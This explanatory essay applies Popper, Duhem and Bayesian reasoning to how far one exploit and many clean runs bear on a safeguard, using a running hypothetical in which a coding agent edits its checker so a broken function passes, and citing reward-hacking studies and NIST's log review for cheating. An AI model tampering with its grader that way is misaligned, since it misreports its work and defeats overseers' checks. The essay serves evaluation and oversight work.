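# What One Exploit and Many Clean Runs Show About a Safeguard

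## The claims that an exploit and a clean run can bear on

A safeguard is anything meant to prevent an unwanted outcome, such as a lock, a spam filter, a sandbox that keeps a program away from the rest of a computer, or the grader that scores an AI system's work. Testing a safeguard occasionally produces an exploit, which is the actual use of a loophole to get past it. A loophole is a flaw that could be used this way, whether or not anyone has done so yet. Far more often, the result is a clean run, meaning a test or use in which nobody observed an exploit. How much an exploit or a clean run should count depends on which claim about the safeguard is in dispute, and people who argue about safeguards often have different claims in mind without noticing.

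Suppose a company asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs with little supervision, to write a function. A script called the checker tests the function and reports a score. The checker is in the agent's workspace, where the agent can edit it. The company runs the job 1,000 times. In one run, the agent edits the checker to report a pass whatever the function does, and gets full marks for a function that does not work. In the other 999, the company's records show no edit. The numbers are invented, but the arrangement is ordinary. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) points out that SWE-bench, a widely used test of coding agents, also keeps test files where the agent can reach them.

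The edit is a case of reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the intended task. The "reward" is the number that a system learns to increase in reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, though the term now covers test scores too. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides the cases by where the fault lies. In some cases the reward is flawed, so behaviour that is valid under the scoring rules misses what the designers wanted. In others the scoring rules are reasonable, but a bug or missing constraint in the environment lets the agent get around the task. The company's checker had a missing constraint, because nobody write-protected its tests, even though the tests themselves may be excellent. Terms vary between sources. *AI Finds A Way* treats "specification gaming" as another name for reward hacking, while Thaman uses it for the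 broader habit of meeting the letter of a goal without its point, and calls editing a verifier "tampering". NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "grader gaming" and distinguishes it from "solution contamination", in which a model obtains information that gives the answer away.

### Three claims about one checker

Write A for the set of actions the checker has to withstand, where an action can be a long sequence of steps. Write D(a) for "action a defeats the checker", meaning that it earns a pass for a function that does not do the job. Then there are three claims to keep apart:

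- Universal: no permitted action defeats the checker. In symbols, ∀a ∈ A: ¬D(a).
- Existential: at least one permitted action defeats it. In symbols, ∃a ∈ A: D(a).
- Distributional: among runs drawn from a stated population R, fewer than a stated share ε defeat it. In symbols, P(defeat | R) < ε.

The agent's edit is an action in A for which D holds, so it proves the existential claim. It also refutes the universal claim, which is the denial of the existential one. This argument holds regardless of the number of clean runs, even if there were 999 million.

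Taken alone, the edit shows only that the share of defeats is above zero, which does not settle the distributional claim. If ε is one in a hundred, one defeat in 1,000 runs fits the claim well but does not prove it. If ε is one in ten thousand, the same record is evidence against the claim, though the edit could still have turned up early by bad luck. Logic alone cannot determine how far the record should shift anyone's belief. That takes Bayesian updating, the rule for revising probabilities as evidence comes in.

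The universal claim implies the distributional ones. If no permitted action defeats the checker, the share of defeats is zero, so every distributional claim with a positive ε holds. One edit that defeats the checker refutes the universal claim, and anyone who relied on that claim then has to count runs to support a distributional one. The failure rate may still be low, since the exploit removes one possible proof of a low rate but doesn't disprove it.

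The company's one edit refutes the universal claim only because the altered checker produced the score. A weakened test file affects the score only if the grading software doesn't overwrite that file before scoring. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, records separately whether a suspected hack is present in a run and whether it was effective. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of longer engineering tasks, likewise counts an exploit attempt even when the agent later reverts it or something blocks it, and also lists the recorded rewards. A blocked attempt is evidence about the agent and, if anything, mildly favorable evidence about the checker.

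### What the claims have to specify

The universal and distributional claims mean little until somebody specifies A or R. A threat model specifies A by listing what an attacker or system is assumed able to do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask that every defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a machine-learning system err, come with assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For the checker, the goal would be to pass without a working function, and the knowledge would include the checker's source code, which the agent can read. The capabilities might be those of Thaman's test environment, where the agent has a command shell, a Python interpreter, and file read and write access, but no network access and only fifteen minutes per task.

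Carlini and colleagues warn that without a threat model a proposed defence is often either unfalsifiable or trivially falsifiable. Both can happen with the checker. If A has no limits, anyone with the administrator's password can refute the universal claim, but nobody learns anything from the result. If A is vague, the checker's author can dismiss each new exploit by saying it was never allowed. An attack from outside the stated threat model can still be useful research, since it may show that the defence has limited value in practice, but Carlini and colleagues do not count it as a break.

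In the definition of A, a "permitted" action is one that the safeguard is supposed to withstand, even if the agent's instructions forbid it. Suppose the company had told the agent to leave the checker alone. The edit would then fall outside the threat model only if that model assumes that the agent obeys instructions. If the company relies on the instruction to protect the checker, its safeguard is the checker and the instruction together, and the edit defeats that safeguard too. If the threat model did assume obedience, the edit shows that the assumption was false but doesn't refute the company's universal claim.

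A distributional claim also needs a population of runs. In *Robustness of Neural Networks*, Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) define a network as probabilistically robust when it is robust with probability at least 1 − ε under a given distribution of inputs. They prefer this to worst-case definitions, which they consider too strong for practical networks to satisfy. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb (2018) estimates the proportion of inputs that violate a property under a stated model of the inputs, arguing that this is more informative than finding only that violations exist. Both approaches measure an average, which one can estimate by sampling and taking the mean, whereas finding the worst case takes a search. However, the result depends on the input distribution as well as the network.

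For the checker, R has to specify the agent, the tasks, the instructions, the file permissions and what counts as one run, and each choice matters. Thaman contrasts benchmarks whose tasks have no honest solution, so that any pass must involve an exploit, with benchmarks where the agent could have done the work properly. A thousand runs on easy functions are weak evidence about what happens when the function is impossible to write. Instructions can differ just as widely. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) has one prompt that asks the agent to reward hack whenever it gets the chance and another that describes such hacks as something only dangerously misaligned AIs would do. Pooling the runs from both prompts may produce a share of runs with an exploit that doesn't describe any situation anyone will face.

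Even with R fixed, the share could be taken among the runs already done or among runs not yet done. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 notice on the statistics of AI evaluation, makes a similar distinction between performance on the particular questions in a benchmark and performance across the larger universe of similar questions. If the company's records are right, it knows that the first share is exactly one run in 1,000. It probably wants the second, which it can only estimate, with an error bar. Published collections of exploits often lack even the first. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes one set of reported cases as examples under particular tasks and scaffolds (the software that surrounds a model and lets it act), not as estimates of how common the behaviour is.

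### "It can" and "it usually won't"

Suppose the engineer who found the edit says that the checker is broken, and the project manager replies that it works. The engineer means that some permitted action defeats the checker. The manager means that fewer than one in a hundred of the company's runs defeat it. Both claims can be true, but the argument can go on for a long time because each side can keep producing evidence for its own claim without addressing the other's. The engineer can repeat the edit on request, and the manager can run another thousand jobs.

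The manager and the engineer may still disagree about which claim the decision requires. If the company uses the checker to compute an average pass rate over 1,000 runs, one false pass changes the average by at most a tenth of a percentage point, and the manager is right to ask how often the agent makes the edit. But if a single pass is enough to send code into a payment system, and somebody who profits from a bad release can steer the agent towards the edit, the past share of edits offers little reassurance, and the engineer's claim that the agent can make the edit matters most.

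The manager's "usually won't" also needs a span of time or a number of runs. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, observes that a prediction that something will happen can be confirmed but never refuted if it has no stated interval. The company could never refute "An agent will edit the checker again," but it could test that prediction if it added "within the next 1,000 runs."

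### Four explanations of a clean run

A confirmed exploit shows that there was a loophole and that the agent used it. A clean run has four possible explanations: there was no loophole, there was one but the agent did not find it, the agent found it but did not use it, or the agent used it and nobody noticed. The 999 clean runs may have different explanations, and the company would like to know how many runs each one accounts for, because each leads to a different expectation about what happens when the agent or the task changes.

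The company can check for a loophole directly by attempting the edit itself, from the agent's account and with the agent's permissions. If the system refuses, this particular loophole is absent, though others may remain. In the running example, the agent has already made the edit successfully in one run. If all 1,000 runs had the same set-up, the loophole was also there in the other 999, so its absence can't explain why any of them were clean. But if the checker happened to be write-protected in some runs, those runs were clean because the agent couldn't edit it.

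An attack that finds no adversarial example has either met a robust classifier or was too weak to find an example that exists, and telling these cases apart is an old problem in the study of adversarial examples. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) propose testing the attack on a network with a planted flaw. For a standard classifier, they keep the network and retrain only its final layer so that an adversarial example certainly exists within the allowed distance of each test input. They then run the original attack on the altered network. If the attack misses the examples known to be there, its failure to find any in the original network should not be trusted as evidence of robustness. A random search with about the same number of tries measures how hard the planted flaw was to find. Failing the test discredits only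 the evaluation, and the defence itself may still be sound.

The company could do something similar by planting a second loophole in a known place. Mouzouni (2026), in *Mapping the Exploitation Surface*, uses a suitable one, a test runner that first looks for a specially named override file and reports five passes out of five if the file exists. Zimmermann and colleagues did not have to consider whether a loophole would be used once found, because an attack algorithm uses whatever it finds. An agent might not, so an untouched planted loophole could mean either that the search was weak or that the agent saw the loophole and passed over it. Mouzouni raises the possibility that an agent reads the test runner, sees the override check, and does nothing about it because it takes its job to be writing code.

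Logs help to separate the two. They show whether the agent opened the checker, listed the file permissions or wrote anything about them in its reasoning. However, *OWE-Bench* cautions that models reveal very different amounts of reasoning, so its reviewers never require any before they count an attempt. A more direct method is to repeat the job and tell the agent where the loophole is, changing nothing else. If it still writes the function honestly, it can leave a known loophole alone, though this does not establish that it knew about the loophole in the original 999 runs. The company can then ask the agent to make the edit, and an agent that fails even then probably lacked the skill. The counting rule matters too. Mouzouni classes a trial as exploitation if any command, file path or file content in the agent's tool calls contains a word such as "override" or "bypass". Under that rule, an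 agent that opened the override file and then went back to its function would seem to count as an exploiter, although "found and left alone" is the better description.

The company also needs to look for runs that only appear clean. A second grader, outside the agent's reach, catches an edit that let a broken function pass. It misses an edit in a run where the function worked anyway, so the company should also compare the checker file before and after each run. Thaman combines both ideas by using a grader outside the sandbox to recompute the answers on hidden data and separately checking the logs for signs of an exploit. A single run can come out as both correct and exploitative. Old logs are worth checking too. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* reports that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reviewed the logs of its own past agent evaluations and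 found several cases of cheating. There were too many logs for people to read, and NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how language models instead scored each log against a list of known kinds of cheating, with an "other" category for anything not on the list. This method is best at finding kinds of cheating that somebody has already thought of. Thaman accordingly treats the exploit rates in his own benchmark as lower bounds, and the company should treat its rate of one edit in 1,000 the same way until it has searched the other 999 runs for edits that its records missed.

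## How logic and probability weigh one exploit against many clean runs

Suppose the company searches the other 999 logs and finds no second edit. It now has one exploit and 999 runs that it can call clean with some confidence. The clean runs can't save the universal claim, although the manager feels that a count of 999 to one ought to settle something in the checker's favour. Philosophers worked out long ago that a single counterexample refutes a universal claim, however many other cases fit it.

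### One case refutes, many cases do not verify

In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of his *Logic of Scientific Discovery*, the philosopher Karl Popper argues that seeing any number of white swans doesn't justify concluding that all swans are white, since the next one may be black. But one black swan would contradict that conclusion. Popper calls this an asymmetry between verifiability and falsifiability, and traces it to the logical form of universal statements, which can never be derived from statements about single cases but can be contradicted by one.

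The claim that no permitted action defeats the checker implies that the agent's edit would fail. The edit succeeded, so the claim is false. Logicians call this form of argument modus tollens. The argument from clean runs looks similar but is invalid. The claim also implies that run 17 will be clean, and it was, but that result implies nothing about the actions the agent didn't take in that run. Adding 998 more clean runs as premises doesn't make the argument valid.

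The existential claim has the opposite weakness, because clean runs can never refute it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* illustrates this with unicorns, since failing to see one in a particular place does not establish that nobody could see one somewhere else. So if the company write-protects the checker and the engineer insists that another loophole exists, no number of clean runs will prove the engineer wrong.

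Clean runs can verify a universal claim if they cover every case. A lock with a four-digit code has 10,000 codes, and a patient person can try them all. The checker has too many cases to test this way. If the agent can choose among 100 commands at each step, even ten steps allow 100^10, or 10^20, sequences.

A mathematical proof can cover cases that nobody has tried. However, Herley and van Oorschot point out in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* that a deduction from a model carries over all the uncertainty about whether the model fits the world. The company might prove that the agent's account cannot write to the checker file, assuming a certain description of how the operating system enforces permissions. But it can only check by observation whether the machine in the office matches that description, and no number of matching observations can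 prove that it always will.

Popper thought that passing a test counted for something, and he wrote that a theory that survives detailed and severe tests has "proved its mettle". His *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959) includes a rule that scientists may not drop such a theory without a good reason, such as the falsification of one of its consequences. Under another rule, science has no end, and anyone who declares a statement finally verified and in no need of further tests has stopped doing science.

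### What a reported exploit takes for granted

The refutation of the checker started from the premise that the edit earned a pass for a function that does not work. The company infers that premise from a log and a score, using several assumptions.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that an experiment in physics can refute only a group of hypotheses, never a single one. Gillies, in *Philosophy of Science in the Twentieth Century*, considers this perhaps Duhem's most important contribution to the philosophy of science. One of Duhem's examples is Newton's theory that light consists of fast-moving particles. Together with assumptions about how matter attracts and repels the particles, the theory implies that light travels faster in water than in air. Foucault's measurements showed that it travels more slowly in water. Many people concluded that light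 does not consist of particles, but Duhem concluded only that at least one proposition in Newton's system was false, since the experiment did not show which. He thought that physicists could have built a particle theory to fit Foucault's result if they had cared enough to try.

The company's refutation also depends on several assumptions. One is that the checker was supposed to withstand the edit. If the threat model gives the agent no write access to the tests, and a technician granted that access by mistake, then the claim doesn't cover the edit. Another is that the detector was right. A monitor that flags any run containing the word "bypass", as Mouzouni's does, would also flag an agent writing a function about heart surgery. A third is that the run used the intended configuration, with the version of the checker that the company actually uses and the grading software that actually assigns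 the score. If any of these assumptions is false, the report can accurately record what the monitor printed without refuting the universal claim.

So the manager can always try to save the claim by giving up an assumption, but doing so has consequences. Duhem describes an experiment by Otto Wiener, who set out to refute F. E. Neumann's hypothesis about the direction in which polarised light vibrates. The hypothesis predicted light and dark bands, and the bands did not appear. Henri Poincaré then showed that Neumann's hypothesis could survive if physicists measured brightness by the average potential energy of the vibration instead of its average kinetic energy. Poincaré had to say exactly what he was changing, and the change had consequences of its own. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that Duhem's position does not imply that one can always save a hypothesis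 by changing other assumptions. If the manager blames the file permissions, somebody can set them correctly and try the edit again.

Popper accepted a good deal of this. He wrote that "no conclusive disproof of a theory can ever be produced", because it is always possible to call the experimental results unreliable or the discrepancy merely apparent. He also listed the usual ways out, which are to invent an auxiliary hypothesis for the occasion, change a definition, or refuse to acknowledge the result. Logic doesn't forbid any of these moves, so Popper answered with a rule of conduct. The supreme rule of his method is that no other rule may protect a scientific statement from falsification. Herley and van Oorschot also warn that people can find it hard to agree on what counts as a falsification. They recommend saying in advance what evidence would refute a claim, because this exposes vague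 claims and hidden assumptions. For the company, that would mean writing down before the runs start which file permissions, which version of the checker and which second grader would make an edit count as a defeat.

Duhem's objection also has less force for safeguards than for physics, as his own comparison suggests. He likened the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer the trouble from the symptoms of the whole patient, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine each piece. An engineer with a software safeguard is much closer to the watchmaker, because she can copy the workspace, correct one setting, replay the edit and swap in another grader. Some doubt remains because she relies on tools to do this. Duhem wrote that the physicist's conclusion is only as valid as his confidence in the other propositions he used. That confidence comes in degrees, so the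 next step is to estimate it as a probability.

### Why exploits and clean runs have to balance

Popper would not have taken that step. He held that evidence never establishes a theory as true "or even as merely 'probable'", because trying to justify such a probability leads to a regress. Using past cases to assign a probability to a generalisation requires a principle that connects past cases to new ones. That principle is also a generalisation, so it needs the same kind of justification, and so on. Bayesians, who treat probability as a measure of belief, don't really refute this. They let each person choose a starting probability, called the prior, and use the probability calculus to work out how the evidence should change it. Popper's objection still applies to the prior, and to any guess about how good the testers are. But a company that has to decide how far to rely on its checker will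 make such guesses anyway, and it is better off making them openly.

Let H be the hypothesis that the safeguard is flawless, and E the event that a test reports an exploit. Either E happens or it doesn't, so

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E).

By the definition of conditional probability, this is the same as

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E),

where P(H|E) is the belief in H that one should hold after seeing E. The right-hand side is the average of the two possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each result is. That average equals the present belief. Since P(E) and P(not E) add up to one, the equation rearranges to

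[P(H|not E) − P(H)] × P(not E) = [P(H) − P(H|E)] × P(E).

The rise in confidence in the safeguard after a clean test, times the probability of a clean test, equals the fall after an exploit, times the probability of an exploit. Yudkowsky (2007) gave this theorem its name in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Nesov, Ruby and colleagues note in a wiki entry of the same title that it is also called the law of total expectation.

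Yudkowsky's main example is a 1631 book by Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. Spee wrote that the courts took a wicked life as proof of guilt, but also a good life, because witches take care to seem virtuous. They treated both fear and the absence of fear in prison as proof too. People who followed one trial saw only one of the two arguments each time and might have found it plausible, but Spee saw both. By the theorem, if a good life is evidence of witchcraft, a wicked life must be evidence against it. Yudkowsky makes the same objection to the claim that an absence of sabotage was evidence of a Japanese-American fifth column.

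An evaluator of AI systems can make this mistake without noticing. She may take an edit to the checker as proof that the agent cheats, and an untouched checker as proof that the agent has learned to hide its cheating. Either inference could appear in a sensible report, but if both raise the same suspicion, she didn't need to run the test. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody can design a set of tests that will, on average, raise their confidence in a fixed proposition. The company can use forty tests to find out whether the checker is flawless, but before running them it can't expect its confidence in the checker to rise on average.

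### Forty clean tests and two searchers

Suppose an evaluator thinks a safeguard is 50% likely to be flawless. If it has a flaw, each independent test has a 5% chance of finding it. Assume for now that there are no false alarms, so a test never reports an exploit in a flawless safeguard. The probability that the next test produces an exploit is 0.5 × 0.05, or 2.5%.

If that happens, belief in flawlessness goes to zero. If the test is clean, Bayes' theorem gives

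0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.513.

An exploit would lower confidence in the safeguard by 50 percentage points, while a clean test would raise it by only 1.28. The two changes balance when multiplied by their probabilities, because a clean test is much more likely: 1.28 × 0.975 ≈ 1.25 and 50 × 0.025 = 1.25.

After 40 clean tests, belief that the safeguard is flawless rises from 50% to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95^40), or 88.6%. A flawed safeguard would pass all 40 only about 13% of the time, so passing them is evidence of flawlessness. The expected rise and fall in belief also balance over the whole batch. Forty clean tests have a probability of 56.4% and raise belief by 38.6 points, while at least one exploit has a probability of 43.6% and lowers it by 50 points. Multiplying each change by its probability gives 21.8 points in both cases.

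If the searcher (whoever or whatever looks for loopholes) finds an existing flaw only 0.01% of the time, 40 clean tests raise belief that the safeguard has no flaw from 50% to 50.1%. It would take about 20,500 clean tests to reach the 88.6% that the first searcher reached in 40. If the searcher finds an existing flaw 99% of the time, one clean test changes belief nearly as much as one exploit does.

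| Chance that one test finds an existing flaw | Chance that the next test yields an exploit | Belief in flawlessness after one exploit | After one clean test | After 40 clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 49.5% | 0% | 99.0% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 0% | 51.3% | 88.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 0% | 50.0% | 50.1% |

The column for one exploit is the same in every row, while the effect of the clean tests depends on who ran them. The likelihood ratio explains the difference. It is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under a rival, and multiplying the odds on the first hypothesis by this ratio gives the new odds. A clean test has probability 1 if the safeguard is flawless and 0.95 if it has a flaw and the 5% searcher is looking, so the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05. Forty clean tests multiply to 7.8, which turns even odds into 7.8 to one,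 or a probability of 88.6%. For the 0.01% searcher, the ratio is 1.0001, and forty clean tests multiply to only 1.004, which barely changes the odds. An exploit is impossible if the safeguard is flawless, so its ratio is zero whoever finds it.

The multiplication is valid only if the tests are independent. Suppose instead that one searcher in twenty knows the trick that defeats the safeguard and uses it every time, while the other nineteen never find it. A single test by a randomly chosen searcher still has a 5% chance of finding the flaw. But if the same searcher runs all 40 tests, the last 39 add no information, and belief stays at 51.3%. Forty runs of one agent with one prompt may be closer to this case than to forty independent tests.

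An evaluator usually doesn't know how hard a flaw would be to find. Suppose she assigns a 50% probability to no flaw, 25% to an easy flaw that each test finds 5% of the time, and 25% to a well-hidden flaw that each test finds 0.01% of the time. Forty clean tests raise the probability of no flaw to 64.0% and lower that of the easy flaw to 4.1%, but they also raise that of the well-hidden flaw to 31.9%. Another forty clean tests raise the probability of no flaw only to 66.5%, because the easy flaw is already unlikely and the tests would almost certainly be clean even if the well-hidden flaw existed.

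The suspicious evaluator is therefore partly right. Clean runs can make a well-hidden loophole more likely, provided that they also make a loophole of any kind less likely, as they do here by lowering the probability from 50% to 36%. The courts Spee described treated every result as evidence of witchcraft. They could legitimately have said that a good life made a careful witch more likely than a careless one, but that would not have been enough to convict anyone.

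### Mistakes in applying the theorem

You can sometimes predict which way your beliefs will move without violating conservation of expected evidence. People sometimes shorten the principle to a rule that you can't, and Demski (2019), in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*, shows the error with the example of a universal law. Someone who mostly believes the law should expect to see no counterexample today, and so to believe it slightly more by evening. The small, likely rise balances a large, unlikely fall. In the example with the 5% searcher, the evaluator can be 97.5% sure before the next test that her belief will go up, but the average change, weighted by probability, is still zero.

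Demski also objects to a careless reading of the slogan that "yes requires the possibility of no". He argues that a yes requires only the possibility of silence, so a test that can return only one verdict can still be informative if it could also have returned none. A search for exploits is such a test, because it can find a working attack but can't certify that none exists. Demski's example from mathematics is closely similar. The axioms of set theory could turn out to prove their own inconsistency, but they could not prove their own consistency without being inconsistent. A proof of inconsistency would still be decisive.

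A clean run means only that no exploit was reported, which is weaker evidence than the absence of an exploit. In the equation, "not E" must therefore stand for "the test reported nothing". A test may report nothing because the searcher missed the loophole, the agent didn't use it, or the monitor overlooked the edit. With published results, a report may also be missing because nobody wrote up the test. An evaluator who treats "no exploit was reported" as "there was no exploit" gives the clean run too much weight.

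The calculation should also include the details of each clean run. Demski argues that people should apply the theorem to everything they know about their reasoning, without first putting it in a very general category. "Clean run" is a general category. If the log shows that the agent tried to write to the checker and got an error, the run is good evidence that the permission works. A run in which the agent finished in three commands without listing the directory is almost no evidence about the permission.

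Bias in the source calls for similar care. For a while, Demski believed that one should ignore the arguments of anybody who had chosen the conclusion beforehand. He gave this up because it would mean ignoring a mathematical proof whenever the mathematician had looked only for a proof and never for a disproof. Likewise, if a company can replay an exploit, it doesn't matter that the tester earned a bonus for finding it. For weaker evidence, Demski's advice is to ask how convincing a case one would expect from such a source anyway, and to update on the difference between that and the case it actually makes. A vendor that designs its own tests could probably show forty clean ones whether or not its product is flawed, so their likelihood ratio is close to one and the buyer should hardly change its opinion of the product. Demski says he is less sure of his advice on good practice than of the mistakes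 themselves, but the likelihood ratio seems to support his advice here.

### When the exploit report may be a false alarm

All of this has assumed that a reported exploit is genuine, and Duhem's objection is that it might not be. Suppose that tests of flawed safeguards report an exploit 5% of the time, and that tests of flawless ones do so 0.5% of the time, because of a misread log or a wrong setting. Starting from 50%, one report leaves belief in flawlessness at

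0.5 × 0.005 ÷ (0.5 × 0.005 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.091,

or 9.1%. The report favours a flaw by ten to one, which is strong evidence but doesn't bring belief to zero. The 0.5% is Duhem's objection in the form of a number, the chance that one of the background assumptions fails in just the way that produces a report.

When exploit reports can be wrong, clean tests can offset a report to some extent. Each clean test has a likelihood ratio of 0.995 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.047, in favour of flawlessness. Forty clean tests and one report, in any order, leave belief in flawlessness at 38.9%, and about fifty clean tests bring it back to 50%. The manager's instinct is sound as long as nobody has checked the report.

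Checking the reported exploit is far more efficient than running new tests. Suppose the engineer replays the edit under the intended permissions, with a second grader to confirm that the function fails. The replay works 90% of the time if the safeguard is flawed in the way reported, and 1% of the time, through the engineer's mistake, if the safeguard is flawless. Starting from the 9.1%, a successful replay lowers belief in flawlessness to about 0.1%, while a failed replay raises it to 49.7%. A failed replay can therefore do about as much to clear the safeguard as fifty new clean tests, and a successful one leaves almost no doubt that it is flawed. Calling an exploit "confirmed" should mean that someone has done this kind of check and the remaining doubt is negligible.

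The manager may instead dismiss all reports on the grounds that monitors are unreliable. Yudkowsky points out that weakening the evidence from an unwelcome result weakens the evidence from the welcome one to the same degree. Suppose monitors were so poor that flawless safeguards also triggered a report in 5% of tests. A report would then have a likelihood ratio of one and leave belief at 50%. A clean test would also have a ratio of one (0.95 ÷ 0.95), so the manager's 999 clean runs would provide no evidence about whether the safeguard is flawless.

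### Two errors with clean runs

Clean runs cannot verify the universal claim, but they can still be evidence for it. A quick reading of Popper encourages the error of giving them no weight. By the theorem, if an exploit would lower an evaluator's belief in the claim, a clean run must raise it. In the first example, an evaluator who would drop to zero after an exploit but stay at 50% after a clean test must expect, by her own figures, to lose an average of 1.25 percentage points on the next test. She should then lower her belief before testing, which would make the test pointless. Clean runs may deserve very little weight, as the 0.01% searcher shows, but they deserve none only if the test had no chance of distinguishing a flawed safeguard from a flawless one.

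The opposite error is to let clean runs restore a universal claim that a confirmed exploit has disproved. Once the odds that the checker is flawless are zero, multiplying them by 1.05 for each clean run leaves them at zero. If the company write-protects the file, it has a new checker and may make a new universal claim about it. Clean runs of the new checker are evidence for that claim, but its starting probability should probably be below 50%, since people who left one loophole open may have left another. The old runs are still evidence about the parts of the checker that haven't changed.

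Logic and probability imply that a confirmed exploit, if it was unlikely beforehand, should move belief in a universal claim much further than one clean run does. The difference shrinks as the search gets better, and it can reverse when the claim is distributional. Suppose the agent defeats the checker in either 1% of runs or 0.01%. The company's single edit favours the higher rate by 100 to one. Each clean run favours the lower rate by 0.9999 to 0.99, a ratio of about 1.01, and over 999 clean runs these ratios multiply to roughly 20,750. The whole record therefore favours the lower rate by more than 200 to one, even though it contains an exploit. This assumes that the runs are independent and that one of the two rates is correct. The company has no particular reason to think that either rate is correct, and a rate of one in 1,000 would fit its record better than both, so it also needs a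 way to estimate the rate without choosing the candidates in advance.

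## How low a failure rate clean runs can establish

The company can ask which failure rates its record makes implausible, instead of considering only the two candidate rates. The arithmetic is simplest for a perfect record, so suppose first that all 1,000 runs were clean. If each run fails independently with probability p, then n runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n.

### The rule of three

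Set that probability to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the failure rate were above 3/n, all n runs would be clean less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the rate.

For the company, the bound is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. So even after 1,000 clean runs, the checker could still give about 3,000 false passes in a million uses. Supporting a failure rate below one in ten thousand takes 30,000 clean runs, and a rate below one in a million takes three million. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

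The bound covers only exploits the company would have noticed. If its monitor catches half of all exploits, 1,000 runs that look clean are consistent with a true exploit rate of up to 0.6%.

### One exploit in a thousand runs

The company's actual record contains one edit. Its effect on the estimated failure rate can be calculated from a uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 100% as equally plausible. After r failures in n runs, the average of the updated belief is (r + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, use the equivalent formula for runs without failure, where n successes in n trials give an expected success rate of (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

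| Exploits in 1,000 runs | Observed share | Average belief, uniform prior | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% | 0.30% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.20% | 0.47% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.30% | 0.63% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.60% | 1.05% |

The first exploit disproves the claim that no run defeats the checker, but it raises the estimated failure rate only from about 0.1% to about 0.2%. With a uniform prior and one exploit in 1,000 runs, the manager's claim that fewer than one run in a hundred defeats the checker still has a probability of about 99.95%.

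The doubling depends on the uniform prior giving zero probability to a failure rate of exactly zero. Anyone who uses that prior has ruled out a flawless safeguard before the first run. Another evaluator might instead give 50% probability to flawlessness and spread the other 50% evenly over all failure rates. After 1,000 clean runs, she is 99.9% sure that the safeguard is flawless, and her estimate of the failure rate is about one in a million. If run 1,001 then produces an exploit, it rules out flawlessness, and her estimate rises roughly two thousandfold to 0.2%, the same as the first evaluator's estimate after those runs.

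She had also become confident on too little evidence. Her prior spread probability evenly over all failure rates, so it gave rates below 0.1% only a thousandth of the total and nearly ruled out well-hidden flaws from the start.

### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers who build aircraft controls and reactor protection systems had to deal with the rule of three long before anyone tested AI agents. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the most quoted requirement is the one for civil transport aircraft, which is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. The official figure excluded software faults, but they thought it unreasonable to exempt software where engineers otherwise quantify risk. The requirement is less extravagant than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure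 over a 30-year lifetime, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 10^−9 per hour takes three billion clean hours, or about 340,000 years of running one copy. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli do a similar calculation for a system with a 10^−9 probability of failing on a ten-hour mission, which gives a mean time to failure of about 10^10 hours. Engineers testing one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would expect to wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli add that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that engineers can rarely afford to test more than ten copies.

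Littlewood and Strigini reach the same place from the Bayesian side. For an observer who starts out with no idea of the failure rate, they derive

P(no failure in the next t hours | t₀ clean hours so far) = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. This observer needs to have seen a billion clean hours to give even odds of a billion more.

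Reliability growth models, which extrapolate the improvement from fixing each fault as it appears, still require impractically long testing to establish very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli tried this extrapolation on data from an experiment in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six bugs. They fitted a line to the logarithms of these probabilities and extended it, which predicted that the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 bugs were removed. Even if the line held that far, finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Frequent faults show up early, so each later fix takes more testing and reduces the failure rate by less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution.

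After a repair, part of the earlier evidence also no longer applies. Growth models mostly assume that fixes work, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make a system worse by any amount. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the repaired software for a long time.

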